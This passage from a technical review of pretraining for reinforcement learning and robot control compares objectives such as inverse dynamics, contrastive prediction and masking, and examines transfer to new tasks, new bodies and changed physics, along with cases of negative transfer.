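Sun and colleagues give two reasons for pretraining without rewards. A network that takes rewards as input does not suit behaviour cloning. Rewards can also change greatly when the task or the recorded behaviour changes, so features that depend on them may transfer less well.

They tested this by adding two reward-based losses, one predicting the immediate reward and the other predicting actions from the total reward still to come. The setup favoured these losses because the downstream policies learned from the same kind of total-reward signal, but performance still did not improve on many tasks.

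#### What happens without each loss

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the objective to find out what each loss contributes, and measured the improvement over training from scratch. Using only the masked loss, or only the forward and inverse losses, gave much worse results than using all three. Removing just the forward or just the inverse loss made results slightly worse when the downstream policies learned from rewards. For behaviour cloning after pretraining on fairly good data, removing the inverse loss improved the results. The inverse loss was the least useful of the three on average.

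These comparisons use one seed per configuration and average over eight tasks, so the small differences are weak evidence. Because all eight tasks use bodies that appeared in pretraining, the ablations cannot show which loss helps with a new body, such as the pendulum.

The details of the masking also seem to matter, judging by other variants that were again tested with one seed. Replacing the masking with multi-step inverse prediction generally gave worse results, as did using the maximum number of gaps from the start. Adding a contrastive loss, or a loss for predicting hidden observations, helped with random pretraining data and hurt with better data. Sun and colleagues suggest that both additions capture more of the visual scene, which is useful when the recorded behaviour is far from what the task requires.

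In a separate test with three seeds, performance fell when the feature vectors were too large. The paper suggests that the extra dimensions may have let the vectors encode irrelevant information.

### How Premier-TACO chooses its wrong answers

Contrastive prediction prevents collapse by training the network to pick the real future from a set of candidates, which would be impossible if all features were the same. The wrong candidates, called *negatives*, determine what the encoder learns. Encoding a fact helps only if it separates the real future from the negatives, so training does not favor facts that all the candidates share.

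Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TACO*, developed the method that Premier-TACO builds on. For a prediction three steps ahead, the TACO objective maximises

I( Zₜ₊₃ ; Zₜ, Uₜ, Uₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₂ )

where Z stands for features of observations and U for features of actions. This extends the forward information of Rakelly and colleagues to several steps and to learned action features, and it has a similar guarantee. At the maximum, two state–action pairs with the same features have the same optimal value.

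In four difficult Control Suite tasks, the learned action features raised scores by between 12% and 70% over a version of TACO without them. The agents learned one task at a time by trial and error, and TACO also used a reward-prediction loss and a loss that compares altered copies of the same image.

Mutual information is hard to compute from images, so TACO estimates it with a loss called InfoNCE. One network combines the current features and the next few actions into a vector g, and another turns each candidate future into a vector h. Each candidate's score is the inner product g·h. The loss is low when the real future scores higher than the negatives, which are the futures of all the other recordings in the batch.

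This choice of negatives works badly when the batch contains several tasks. If a recording shows a walker and most of the candidates show a hopper or a robot arm, the network can reject those candidates from the body alone. It then learns to recognise bodies and backgrounds but learns little about how actions change a scene. A larger batch would contain more negatives from the same task, but the batch size needed would grow with the number of tasks.

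In Premier-TACO, Zheng and colleagues predict three steps ahead and use a single negative, drawn at random from the five frames before and the five frames after the target in the same episode. The ten possible negatives include the current frame. All of them show the same body in the same scene, so the network has to predict how far the actions would have moved the body.

With h⁺ for the real future and h⁻ for the negative, the loss for one recording is

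−log [ exp(g·h⁺) / ( exp(g·h⁺) + exp(g·h⁻) ) ]

The published formula omits the exponentials, as does the one in the TACO paper. As written, it is undefined whenever the ratio of inner products is negative. The standard form of InfoNCE includes the exponentials.

Premier-TACO's new negatives weaken its theoretical justification. InfoNCE estimates mutual information when the negatives are drawn at random from all the data, and with only two candidates its estimate cannot exceed one bit. Zheng and colleagues still describe Premier-TACO as optimising mutual information, but a loss with a single negative from nearby frames does not estimate the quantity in TACO's guarantee.

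This objective also introduces a new weakness. A fixed goal marker looks the same in every frame of an episode, so it cannot help distinguish the real future from the negative. Unless the marker affects how things move, training does little to make the encoder keep it.

The change made a large difference. With the same pretraining data, TACO reached 47.5% of the expert's score on ten held-out Control Suite tasks, and Premier-TACO reached 79.0%. On Meta-World, Premier-TACO performed 25% better than TACO while using a batch an eighth the size (512 recordings instead of 4,096). It also beat TACO at every batch size tested on the Control Suite.

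The exact width of the window mattered less, and three, five or seven frames on each side gave similar results. One and nine frames gave worse results. With one, the negative may be too similar to the real future to tell apart, and with nine it is too easy to tell apart. Using all ten negatives instead of one raised the average only from 79.0% to 79.8% and needed much more computation.

A moving background remains a problem for contrastive losses. *StarWM* guides the network's attention over the image with inverse dynamics, which picks out regions that the agent controls, and a contrastive loss, which picks out regions that change coherently over time. When the background showed video frames in random order, both losses directed attention to the agent. When the video played in its normal order, the background also changed coherently, so the contrastive loss directed some of the attention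 there.

### Which objective works best?

Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023) make the strongest case for inverse dynamics in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*. They pretrained the same encoder with each of five objectives on six simulated datasets of expert demonstrations, mostly of robot manipulation, then froze it and trained a small policy on a few demonstrations of one task. Inverse dynamics was the only objective that consistently beat training from scratch. When the pretraining data included the downstream tasks, it matched policies that received the simulator's true state instead of images.

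Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested what the features contained by training a network to predict the true state from them. The network did about as well with forward features as with inverse ones on its training data, but much worse with forward features on new data. They conclude that forward prediction kept the relevant information but also so much irrelevant detail that the network overfitted.

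One of their forward objectives was to reconstruct the next image, and the other was contrastive. Neither predicted features with a momentum target as SMART does, so the result does not apply directly to SMART's forward loss.

They explain the advantage of inverse dynamics with a simplified model. Suppose a hidden state s changes according to s′ = As + Ba + noise, where A and B are matrices. Ignoring the noise, the action is

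a = B⁺s′ − B⁺As

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, which undoes its effect. The action is then a linear function of the two states, which is easy to learn once the encoder has found them. Forward prediction of images also has to learn how to draw the scene from the state, which may be much harder than reading the state from the scene.

The same equation is consistent with the failure in catcher. If the actions don't affect the fruit, the rows of B for the fruit are zero, and so are the matching columns of B⁺. The fruit's position then disappears from the formula, as long as it doesn't influence the paddle. In manipulation, the objects that matter are usually ones the robot moves. Expert actions also depend on where the objects are, whereas random paddle movements don't depend on the fruit. Both differences favour inverse dynamics in the manipulation experiments.

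Behaviour cloning, the other objective that predicts actions, runs into a problem in pretraining when the goal is not visible in the image, because experts with different goals act differently in the same situation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the actions average out completely, so the best cloning encoder can map every image to zero. Inverse dynamics avoids this because the next observation shows what the expert did, whatever the goal was.

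The experiments used only simulated expert data, with one body per dataset, so the advantage may not hold in other settings. The Control Suite comparison by Zheng and colleagues pooled several bodies and used recordings of agents that were still learning. There, an inverse-dynamics encoder reached 61.7% of the expert's score, and an encoder that predicted its own future features reached 62.4%.

#### Are elaborate objectives necessary?

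*PASTA* (Boige, Flet-Berliac et al., 2023) found that a much simpler objective can match SMART's. It pretrained the same type of network on recordings of four simulated bodies, using several objectives. One version learned to predict randomly masked parts of each recording, another learned to predict the next part, and the rest used masking schemes from SMART and a related method, MTM. The downstream tests covered imitation, offline reinforcement learning, sensor failures and changes in gravity, with five seeds each. Plain random masking had the highest average score.

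Random masking includes much of what SMART's losses do separately, which makes this result less surprising. The network has to predict forward when the mask covers the next state, and solve the inverse problem when it covers an action between two visible states.

But these networks received joint angles and velocities instead of images. They did not have to pick out useful visual details and ignore the rest, so the result does not show that random masking would make an image encoder keep the right information. Boige and colleagues also reimplemented SMART and adapted it to their input format.

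Treating each number in the state as a separate element, rather than the whole state as one element, was alone enough to raise the best imitation score on the hopper from 0.85 to 1.08 times the expert's. On the half-cheetah, the score was about 1.15 times the expert's with either format.

#### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work mostly combines objectives. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) starts from forward prediction over several steps and adds an inverse loss and a backward loss, which models the transition backwards in time. On a simulated cube-manipulation task, each added loss improved performance, and using both worked best. Contrastive versions of these losses did better than versions that minimised squared error. The benefit of combining losses is consistent with SMART's ablations, where different prediction tasks complemented each other, although *Σ-LeWM*'s evidence comes from a single task.

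Inverse dynamics can also make use of recordings without task labels. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) makes it a separate pretraining phase for vision-language-action models, because even aimless robot movements show which action causes which change. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) learns from videos that also lack recorded actions. Its inverse model compares two frames about a second apart and describes the change with entries from a learned codebook, which replace the missing actions. Without recorded actions to show what the robot caused, these entries can also include changes it did not cause.

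The ranking reverses for agents that operate software through its screen. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) pretrained such agents on five million screen changes. Describing the next screen from the current one and the action gave the best downstream score, 54.4%. Describing the previous screen gave 52.2%, and inverse dynamics did poorly. The paper attributes this to how little information the inverse target contains, since an action is only a type and screen coordinates, while a description of the next screen is rich text. The inverse task was also so easy that its loss soon fell to a low level, leaving little more to learn.

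Even when two objectives both aim to describe the whole scene, they can lead an encoder to keep different information. Kosova and Croce (2026), in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, trained two identical video encoders on the same control environment, one to reconstruct pixels and the other to predict features. The reconstruction encoder retained substantially more information about the physical state and was slightly better at predicting one step ahead. But when predictions were fed back in to predict further ahead, errors built up more slowly with the predictive encoder. It was also less sensitive to small visual disturbances and relied more on earlier frames. The encoder that captures the current state most accurately is therefore not necessarily the best one for planning many steps ahead.

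## Does pretraining on a few tasks help with new tasks, new bodies and changed physics?

Sun and colleagues (2023) pretrained SMART on cartpole-swingup, hopper-hop, cheetah-run, walker-stand and walker-run. On five held-out tasks, including two with new bodies, the pretrained network generally learned faster than one trained from scratch and scored higher at both the start and end of training. On most of these tasks, it also beat a network pretrained on recordings from the target task itself.

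That last advantage generally disappeared on the five less similar tasks, which included catching a ball in a cup and controlling swimmers with 6 and 15 links, but the pretrained network still worked on most of them. Each of these results comes from a single seed, but the overall pattern fits Sun and colleagues' expectation that the benefit shrinks as the downstream task becomes less similar to the pretraining tasks.

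### Ten held-out tasks with few demonstrations

Premier-TACO's test, published in 2024, was harder. Zheng and colleagues pretrained on six Control Suite tasks and held out ten others, including humanoid walking and dog trotting. For most tasks they supplied 20 expert demonstrations of 500 steps each, a tenth of the downstream data in SMART's experiment. They supplied 100 for the humanoid and the dog. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the expert's.

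| Held-out task | Body | Scratch | SMART | Premier-TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finger-spin | familiar | 34.8 | 44.2 | 75.2 |
| hopper-hop | familiar | 8.0 | 14.2 | 75.3 |
| walker-walk | familiar | 30.4 | 54.1 | 88.0 |
| humanoid-walk | familiar | 15.1 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| dog-trot | familiar | 52.7 | 59.7 | 93.9 |
| cup-catch | new | 56.8 | 66.8 | 98.9 |
| reacher-hard | new | 34.6 | 52.1 | 81.3 |
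| cheetah-run | new | 25.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| quadruped-walk | new | 61.1 | 45.4 | 83.2 |
| quadruped-run | new | 45.0 | 27.9 | 76.8 |
| Mean, familiar bodies | | 28.2 | 38.1 | 76.8 |
| Mean, new bodies | | 44.5 | 46.7 | 81.2 |
| Mean, all ten | | 36.4 | 42.4 | 79.0 |

The last three rows are simple means of the rows above. The published averages for scratch and SMART, 38.2 and 42.9, are slightly too high to be means of the individual scores.

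SMART scored only six points above the scratch baseline on average, and it fell well below scratch on both quadruped tasks. A new body alone cannot explain the quadruped results, because SMART beat scratch by 10 to 18 points on the other three tasks with new bodies. The two methods also differ in architecture as well as pretraining. The scratch baseline was a small convolutional network, whereas SMART uses a transformer, which may need more than 20 demonstrations. Testing whether pretraining hurt SMART on the quadruped would require a comparison with the same transformer trained from random weights.

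Premier-TACO had the highest score on every task. Its advantage over training from scratch was 49 points on familiar bodies and 37 on new ones, so most of the benefit carried over. Other pretraining objectives also transferred to new bodies. On the five tasks with new bodies, an encoder pretrained on inverse dynamics averaged 68.9, and one pretrained to predict its own future features averaged 66.7. On quadruped-walk, inverse dynamics scored 82.4 and Premier-TACO scored 83.2, which is too close to rank them. However, all these tasks come from one simulator with a common visual style, so a new body here is less visually novel than a new robot in a new laboratory would be.

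These results call for some caution because each score averages only the best three of 100 checkpoints, and the main text lists humanoid-walk as both a pretraining task and a held-out task, although the appendix refers to humanoid-stand in pretraining. Excluding humanoid-walk would hardly change the comparison, since the averages for the other nine tasks are 82.0 for Premier-TACO and 38.7 for training from scratch.

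### Robot arms and a new camera

On Meta-World, where only the task changes, Zheng and colleagues pretrained on ten tasks and tested on eight others with five demonstrations each. Premier-TACO succeeded 75.8% of the time, SMART 53.9% and training from scratch 43.6%. SMART did better here than on the Control Suite, but it did worse than training from scratch on three of the eight tasks.

Premier-TACO again clearly beat learning from scratch on four held-out Meta-World tasks when the camera was moved to a different corner, though the paper reports this result only as a chart. The five downstream demonstrations came from the new camera, and the encoder's weights continued to change during behaviour cloning. The test therefore shows that the pretrained weights were a good starting point for learning the new view. It does not show whether a trained policy would still work if its camera moved after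 deployment, when it would have no demonstrations from the new view.

LIBERO was the least favourable benchmark for pretraining. After pretraining on its 90 short tasks, Zheng and colleagues tested eight of the ten long ones, again with five demonstrations per task. Premier-TACO reached 58.0%, compared with 40.3% for training from scratch. Most other methods made little difference, and three of them did worse than training from scratch, including cloning the demonstrations of all 90 tasks at once (38.9%).

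One LIBERO task asks the robot to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate. With an encoder trained from scratch, the robot succeeded 43.3% of the time. Every pretrained encoder did worse, and the best of them, Premier-TACO, reached 30.7%. The task depends on telling the two mugs apart, but their identities never change during an episode, so Premier-TACO's objective does little to make the encoder retain them. That could explain why Premier-TACO did worse than training from scratch, but not why encoders pretrained in other ways also did.

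### New tasks for a familiar robot

When the body stays the same, pretraining can focus on how that body responds to its motors. Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) did this for two four-legged robots and a humanoid in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*. They first trained an exploration policy, rewarded for reaching states where several inverse-dynamics models disagreed, since more data would help most there. They used seven million samples from this exploration per robot to train a network to predict which action produces a desired change in the robot's joint readings. They then built this network into both the policy and the value estimator, which predicts future reward, and trained everything further by reinforcement learning.

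Over nine tasks with five seeds each, the pretrained network needed 36.2% fewer training iterations than the same network with random weights to reach 90% of the random-weight network's final performance. Its final performance was only 4.3% higher, so pretraining mainly saved time. The iteration count excludes the exploration run, but each robot needs only one such run for all its later tasks.

The same architecture with random weights is a rather weak baseline, because it has about four times as many parameters as the small network that locomotion researchers normally use. The small network converged 9.5% faster than this random baseline on average, and on jumping and humanoid walking it also converged faster than the pretrained network. The pretrained network was clearly faster than the small one on several other tasks. On climbing down, for example, it needed 41.8% fewer iterations than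 the random baseline, while the small network needed 35.3% more.

Five of the nine tasks took place on parkour terrain, while the pretraining data came only from flat or mildly rough ground. Pretraining still reduced the number of iterations on all five, by 16% to 57%. However, the benefit depended on having enough pretraining data. In tests on two climbing tasks, networks pretrained on 7,000 or 70,000 samples did worse than networks that started from random weights, probably because they had overfitted.

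Pretraining on many more tasks does not remove the need for further training. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q on 200 simulated tasks and held out 28. MR.Q learns features that predict the next features, the reward and the end of the episode, but it does not plan with these predictions. They compared it with Newt, an earlier method that plans with a learned model.

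Before any training on the held-out tasks, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.13 and Newt 0.09. After 200,000 steps on each task, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt 0.55, with MR.Q ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. Pretraining lasted ten million steps, an average of 50,000 per task, so each held-out task received four times as much training as the average pretraining task. The experiment had no baseline trained from scratch, so it cannot separate the benefit of pretraining from that of the 200,000 steps. It shows that the choice of pretraining method affects performance on new tasks, and that a policy pretrained on 200 tasks still performs poorly on a new one before training on it.

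### New robots

Robots differ in the number and order of their joints, which makes it hard to transfer a whole policy between them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *H-Zero*, solved this by mapping each robot's joints to a common list according to their role, such as knee or ankle. They put zeros in the entries for joints a robot lacked, and aligned the joints' directions and neutral positions. A single policy could then control every robot. They pretrained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, using one to five robots.

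The test on other robots involved no further training. The score was the fraction of an episode that a robot completed before the episode ended early, as it does when a robot falls. The table averages the scores over robots that were in none of the four training sets. The quadrupeds stand on their hind legs.

| Robots in pretraining | Eight other humanoids | Two other quadrupeds |
|---|---|---|
| One humanoid (H1) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
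| Two humanoids (H1, N1) | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Three humanoids (H1, N1, G1) | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| The same three and a quadruped (A1) | 0.76 | 0.85 |

With one robot in pretraining, the policy transferred almost only to that robot's successor model, on which it completed 99% of the episode. Adding a second humanoid improved transfer greatly, but adding a third had almost no effect. Adding a quadruped helped much more on other quadrupeds and did not change the humanoid average. This last training set produced the paper's headline figure, which is that the pretrained policy lasts up to 81% of the episode on unseen robots (the individual scores average 78%). Most of the improvement over three humanoids comes from the quadrupeds, so more diverse pretraining helped mainly on robots similar to the ones added.

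The averages also hide large changes for individual robots. A humanoid called Adam completed 85% of the episode with the three-humanoid policy, but only 17% after the quadruped was added to the training set. Another humanoid, T1, rose from 48% to 99%. Developers therefore cannot rely on the average to predict how well such a policy will work on a particular new robot.

When Lin and colleagues gave the policy each robot's masses, link lengths and motor strengths as inputs, its average score on unseen robots fell from 0.58 to 0.41. These descriptions formed a separate cluster for each robot, which suggests that a new robot's description was itself unfamiliar input. Doubling the usual range of random physics variation during pretraining raised the score from 0.53 to 0.58, but quadrupling it lowered the score to 0.47.

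Brief fine-tuning brought the pretrained policy close to the performance of one trained from scratch. On Adam, the pretrained policy's return was 20 at first, 49 after 1,000 training epochs and 52 after 2,000. Training from scratch reached 53 after 20,000 epochs, but it may have reached that level sooner, because Lin and colleagues report no earlier result. Pretraining took 50,000 epochs, so it saves training only if developers reuse the policy on several robots. On physical robots, the pretrained policy moved jerkily and drifted off course until Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it.

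#### When robots' data conflict

Pretraining on recorded data from other robots can also speed up learning. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) recorded data from 16 simulated robots (nine quadrupeds, six bipeds and a hexapod). They pretrained on all but one robot by offline reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned on the one left out. Learning was markedly faster with this pretraining for all three robots they show, the quadruped Badger and the bipeds G1 and Cassie.

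The result was less favourable when one policy trained on all 16 robots at once was compared with a separate policy for each. With expert data, the two approaches performed equally well. When 70% of the data came from early, unskilled stages of training, the shared policy raised the return of the quadruped Go2 from 13.8 to 52.4 but lowered that of the humanoid H1 from 54.5 to 6.0 and that of G1 from 78.9 to 0.9.

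Abe and colleagues trace these losses to conflicting gradients. When the gradients from two robots' data point in opposing directions, their updates to the shared weights partly cancel. Such conflicts became more common as the share of poor data grew and as the set of robots became more varied. Robots with similar bodies tended to have better-aligned gradients (r = 0.63 over all pairs). Robots that gained from sharing also had better-aligned gradients than robots that lost (r = 0.815), but that correlation is based on only six robots.

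To fix this, they sorted the robots into groups by body structure and updated the policy for one group at a time. This raised the average return from 44.2 to 52.0 with the same number of updates and the same amount of data. Grouping the robots by general type, such as biped or quadruped, gave worse results than not grouping them, so the relevant similarity is more detailed than the number of legs.

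G1 learned faster after pretraining on other robots, but failed almost completely when it shared a policy with them. A likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning uses only G1's data, so gradients from other robots can't cancel its updates.

### Pretraining without any robots

If pretraining on robot data teaches a network general regularities of control, such as that states change smoothly, the network might also learn them from other data. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this with a transformer in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*. With its weights fixed, the transformer receives about 1,000 state-action pairs from an unfamiliar task and predicts the actions for further states from the same recording.

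For pretraining they generated millions of small artificial datasets from three kinds of random mathematical problem. One kind was a Markov decision process with an approximately solved policy. Another was a series of unconnected one-step choices. The third was a linear system, in which the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + bₐ + noise

where A makes the state change slowly and bₐ is a fixed push that depends on the chosen action a. None of these problems describes a robot's body or sensors.

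The comparison network had the same architecture and training budget but learned from three tasks in VMAS, which simulates several agents moving in two dimensions. Both networks then had to choose among nine actions, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Accuracy on VMAS tasks | Synthetic pretraining | Pretraining on three VMAS tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The three pretraining tasks | 0.55 | 0.83 |
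| Held-out tasks | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network that had never been trained on VMAS was more than twice as accurate on the held-out tasks. Results were similar on recordings from simulated and real robots. A network pretrained on some of these datasets did very well on them but performed at chance on the others, while the network pretrained on synthetic data was above chance on all of them. Its accuracy on the four real-robot datasets averaged 17%, with 64 possible actions to choose from.

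The variety of the pretraining data probably explains much of this. A network that trains repeatedly on three tasks can memorise how to act in each. Each synthetic dataset was different, and the researchers shuffled the order of its inputs, so the network could succeed only by working out the rule from the examples. Of the three generators, the linear systems were the most useful and matched the full mixture on real-robot data. They were also the only ones with smoothly changing states, so smoothness may be a large part of what transferred.

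The comparison measures how well the networks predict recorded actions, which is a poor guide to whether a robot succeeds. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues caution that their networks are small, and that larger ones might not fail so badly on unfamiliar robots. The synthetic network started ahead when fine-tuned on robot data, but on some datasets networks trained from scratch overtook it after only 1,000 to 5,000 samples.

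### A heavier torso

A new robot changes the body, the physics and often the controls together, so the experiments above cannot isolate the effect of changed physics. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) comes closer. Zhao took a controller that plans from images, trained it on walker-walk with the normal walker, and then made the torso three or five times as heavy. The controller was reliable on the normal walker but brittle on the heavier ones, where it still chose actions with confidence even though they no longer suited the body.

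Zhao gave a short series of images to a separate, frozen encoder, which had been pretrained to predict the features of later observations. Its features for the heavier walkers lay in a different region from those for the normal one, so a simple measure of distance could detect the change. But the distance does not indicate which motor command to alter, or by how much. Penalising uncertain plans did not fix the controller, and neither did applying one correction in all conditions. Fine-tuning the controller directly could improve its behaviour on a heavier walker, but made it worse on the normal one.

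What worked was to leave the controller alone and add a small correction network for each torso weight:

action = controller's action + correction for this weight

If the features look normal, the system applies no correction. Zhao trained each correction on attempts with the heavier walker. The training loss moves the corrected action a towards an action a⁺ from a more successful stretch of behaviour and away from an action a⁻ from a less successful one:

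loss = max(0, m + d(a, a⁺) − d(a, a⁻))

Here d is the distance between two actions and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the corrected action is at least m closer to a⁺ than to a⁻.

The corrections gave no consistent improvement with weakly separated pairs, but with pairs whose returns differed more, they improved the score at both weights. This held on a first set of 30 test episodes and, without retraining, on a second set (p < 0.001 in all four cases). The corrections did not harm performance on the normal walker. The largest gains came in the worst episodes, so the corrections mainly prevented severe failures.

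The 30 seeds vary the test episodes, but the controller comes from a single training run, so the statistics are strong evidence about that controller and weaker evidence about others. Zhao assigned the corrections by hand because the features reliably separated normal from heavy walkers but could not distinguish shifts more finely.

### Which gains survive?

The benefits of pretraining carry over best when a familiar body gets a new task and some data from that task are available. They often carry over to a new body too, especially one that resembles the bodies in pretraining, but the policy usually needs training on the new robot before it works well. When the physics changes, the most important factor seems to be whether the policy can train under the new conditions before it is tested. Fan and colleagues' robots still learned faster on terrain that was absent from pretraining, because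 they could train on it. Zhao's controller was tested with a heavier torso without such training, and it recovered only with corrections learned from the heavier body.

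## When does pretraining make a new task harder?

Pretraining causes *negative transfer* when a network does worse on a new task than it would have without pretraining. SMART's low scores on the quadruped tasks are only a possible example, because they lack a matching untrained baseline. Extra training can do similar harm to a policy that already works.

Researchers have proposed several causes. The pretrained features may suit only the old tasks, or the training may have covered too few tasks. Long training may leave weights that are hard to train further. Fine-tuning may overwrite features that a new task needs.

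### Features that suit only the old games

In 2024, *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced the Atari Pre-training Benchmark, which isolates the effect of the pretraining objective. Every encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and is pretrained on the same ten million steps, 200,000 from each of 50 games, recorded while an agent was still learning to play. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train new layers on top of it, one game at a time, using 50,000 frames of expert play.

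They test each encoder on the 50 pretraining games, on ten others of a similar type, such as shooting games, and on five unlike any of the 50. The five are an arithmetic game, a human-cannonball game, a tile-matching game (Klax), the board game Othello, and Surround, in which players try to trap each other with the trails they leave. The table gives interquartile means over three seeds for behaviour cloning.

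| Pretraining objective | Data used | 50 familiar games | 10 similar games | 5 distant games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen random weights) | none | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Match two altered copies of a frame (CURL) | images | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Match a frame with a later one (ATC) | video | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Fill in a mostly hidden later frame (SiamMAE) | video | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
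| Predict future features (SPR) | video, actions | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Inverse dynamics | video, actions | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Behaviour cloning | images, actions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Predict actions from the reward still to come (Decision Transformer) | video, actions, rewards | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Estimate each action's future reward (CQL-M) | video, actions, rewards | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
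| The same, as a distribution (CQL-D) | video, actions, rewards | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

A score of 0 matches a random player and 1 matches a trained reference agent. The distant games use a different reference agent, so scores are comparable only within a column.

Objectives that use rewards did best on familiar games but did worse than video objectives on distant ones. On familiar games, the three reward objectives averaged 0.31, compared with 0.19 for the three video objectives (the two in the table and a close variant of ATC). On distant games, the reward objectives averaged 0.43 and the video objectives 0.51.

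Images of the encoders' strongest responses suggest why. In Space Invaders, encoders trained by behaviour cloning or CQL-D concentrated on the player's ship, while the ATC encoder did not. The same focus appeared in Assault, a shooting game absent from pretraining, where it is useful. It is less useful in Surround, where the player starts in a different place and also has to avoid trails.

Using actions in pretraining does not by itself explain the pattern, because inverse dynamics, which predicts actions, was nearly the best objective on distant games. The scores on distant games also rest on few games. Every encoder, even the untrained one, beat the reference agent at Othello, and none reached more than about 3% of the reference agent's score at Klax. The interquartile mean discards most of these extreme results, so it mainly reflects the other three games. ATC beat inverse dynamics on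 only one of those three, the human-cannonball game.

The results of reinforcement learning on the new games, with 50,000 steps of play, partly support this. CQL-M had the highest score on familiar games (0.19) and similar ones (0.18), so its features carried over to new games of a known type. On distant games its score fell to 0.07, less than half that of inverse dynamics (0.16). The Decision Transformer, which also uses rewards, did comparatively well on distant games, scoring 0.14.

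All the pretrained encoders in the table beat frozen random weights on distant games, so none of these results is negative transfer in the strict sense. But performance on the pretraining games is a poor guide to which objective will help on a very different game.

#### More data and better players

More skilled play in the pretraining data had a similar effect. The researchers drew ten million steps each time from the earliest stages of the agent's training, a mixture of stages, or the latest stages of that mixture. For behaviour cloning, the score on familiar games rose with skill, from 0.18 to 0.21 to 0.24. On distant games, it was 0.41 with the earliest data, 0.44 with the mixture and 0.33 with the most skilled play. CQL-D followed the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to skilled players repeating the same successful patterns, which makes their recordings less varied.

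A larger dataset also helped mainly on familiar games. Increasing it from one million to 100 million steps raised CQL-D's score on familiar games from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered its score on similar games from 0.19 to 0.16. ATC's score on distant games fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The encoders trained for only ten passes over the largest dataset, compared with 100 over the others, so they may have trained too little to benefit fully from it.

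#### What the objective treats as the same

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) looked directly at how an objective shapes features. They trained two networks of the same design to find a goal in a maze, and both succeeded. One used DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and estimates rewards only as an aid.

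The researchers then measured which positions had similar features in each network. In DQN, features were similar for positions that play equivalent roles in the maze, such as matching junctions in mirror-image branches. In PPO, they were similar for positions with the same best move, even if the positions had little else in common. These groupings are quite different, since only 5% of the pairs of positions that share a best move also play equivalent roles.

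DQN and PPO also collect data differently, which could have caused the difference. To check this, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network that estimates rewards, as DQN does, but learns only from its current policy's experience, as PPO does. Its features resembled DQN's, which suggests that the training objective caused the difference.

Features organised around the best move can hinder a policy when the goal changes. Two junctions where the best move used to be left may now need different moves, and a policy built on frozen features could struggle to tell them apart. Halvagal and colleagues found that, on the Atari games they selected, features reflecting the structure of the environment transferred better than those reflecting the choice of action. The Atari Pre-training Benchmark gives this only mixed support. On distant games, one version of value estimation beat behaviour cloning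 (0.49 to 0.44) and the other did worse (0.39).

### Training on too few tasks

The clearest case of negative transfer comes from small networks that correct the actions of a larger policy. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) froze a vision-language-action model that had been fine-tuned on all 130 LIBERO tasks, then added a second network, which they call an editor. The model proposes five actions. The editor takes the scene and these actions as input and outputs five revised actions for the robot to carry out. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward only when the robot completes the task.

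The researchers trained editors on 2, 16 or 112 tasks and tested them on 18 others without further training. They compared three designs. A *replacement* editor outputs complete new actions, and a *penalised correction* editor outputs amounts to add to the proposed actions. Both are penalised in training for departing from the proposed actions. A *capped correction* editor is trained without this penalty, but its corrections cannot exceed a fixed size.

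| Success on 18 held-out tasks (%) | Replacement | Penalised correction | Capped correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editor | 23.0 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| Editor trained on 2 tasks | 5.4 | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| Editor trained on 16 tasks | 40.3 | 45.1 | 23.1 |
| Editor trained on 112 tasks | 57.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

(The scores without an editor come from the tests of the two-task editors and varied slightly between tests.)

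When trained on two tasks, all three editors made the held-out tasks harder. The replacement editor cut success on them from 23.00% to 5.44%, although it raised success on its two training tasks from 18% to 87%.

Huang and colleagues ran the policy with and without the editor from the same starting positions, so they could count the episodes that the editor *rescued* (only the edited policy succeeded) and *harmed* (only the original policy succeeded). The two-task replacement editor rescued 4.1% of all episodes and harmed 21.6%, or about 94% of the original successes. With 112 training tasks, it rescued 40.4% and harmed 6.2%. Chance differences between two runs of the unedited policy produce about 2% harm on their own.

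Average success can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. With the capped editor trained on 16 tasks, overall success was almost unchanged, but it rose 12 points on tasks in scenes from the editor's training and fell 9 points on tasks in other scenes.

#### How strong is the evidence for breadth?

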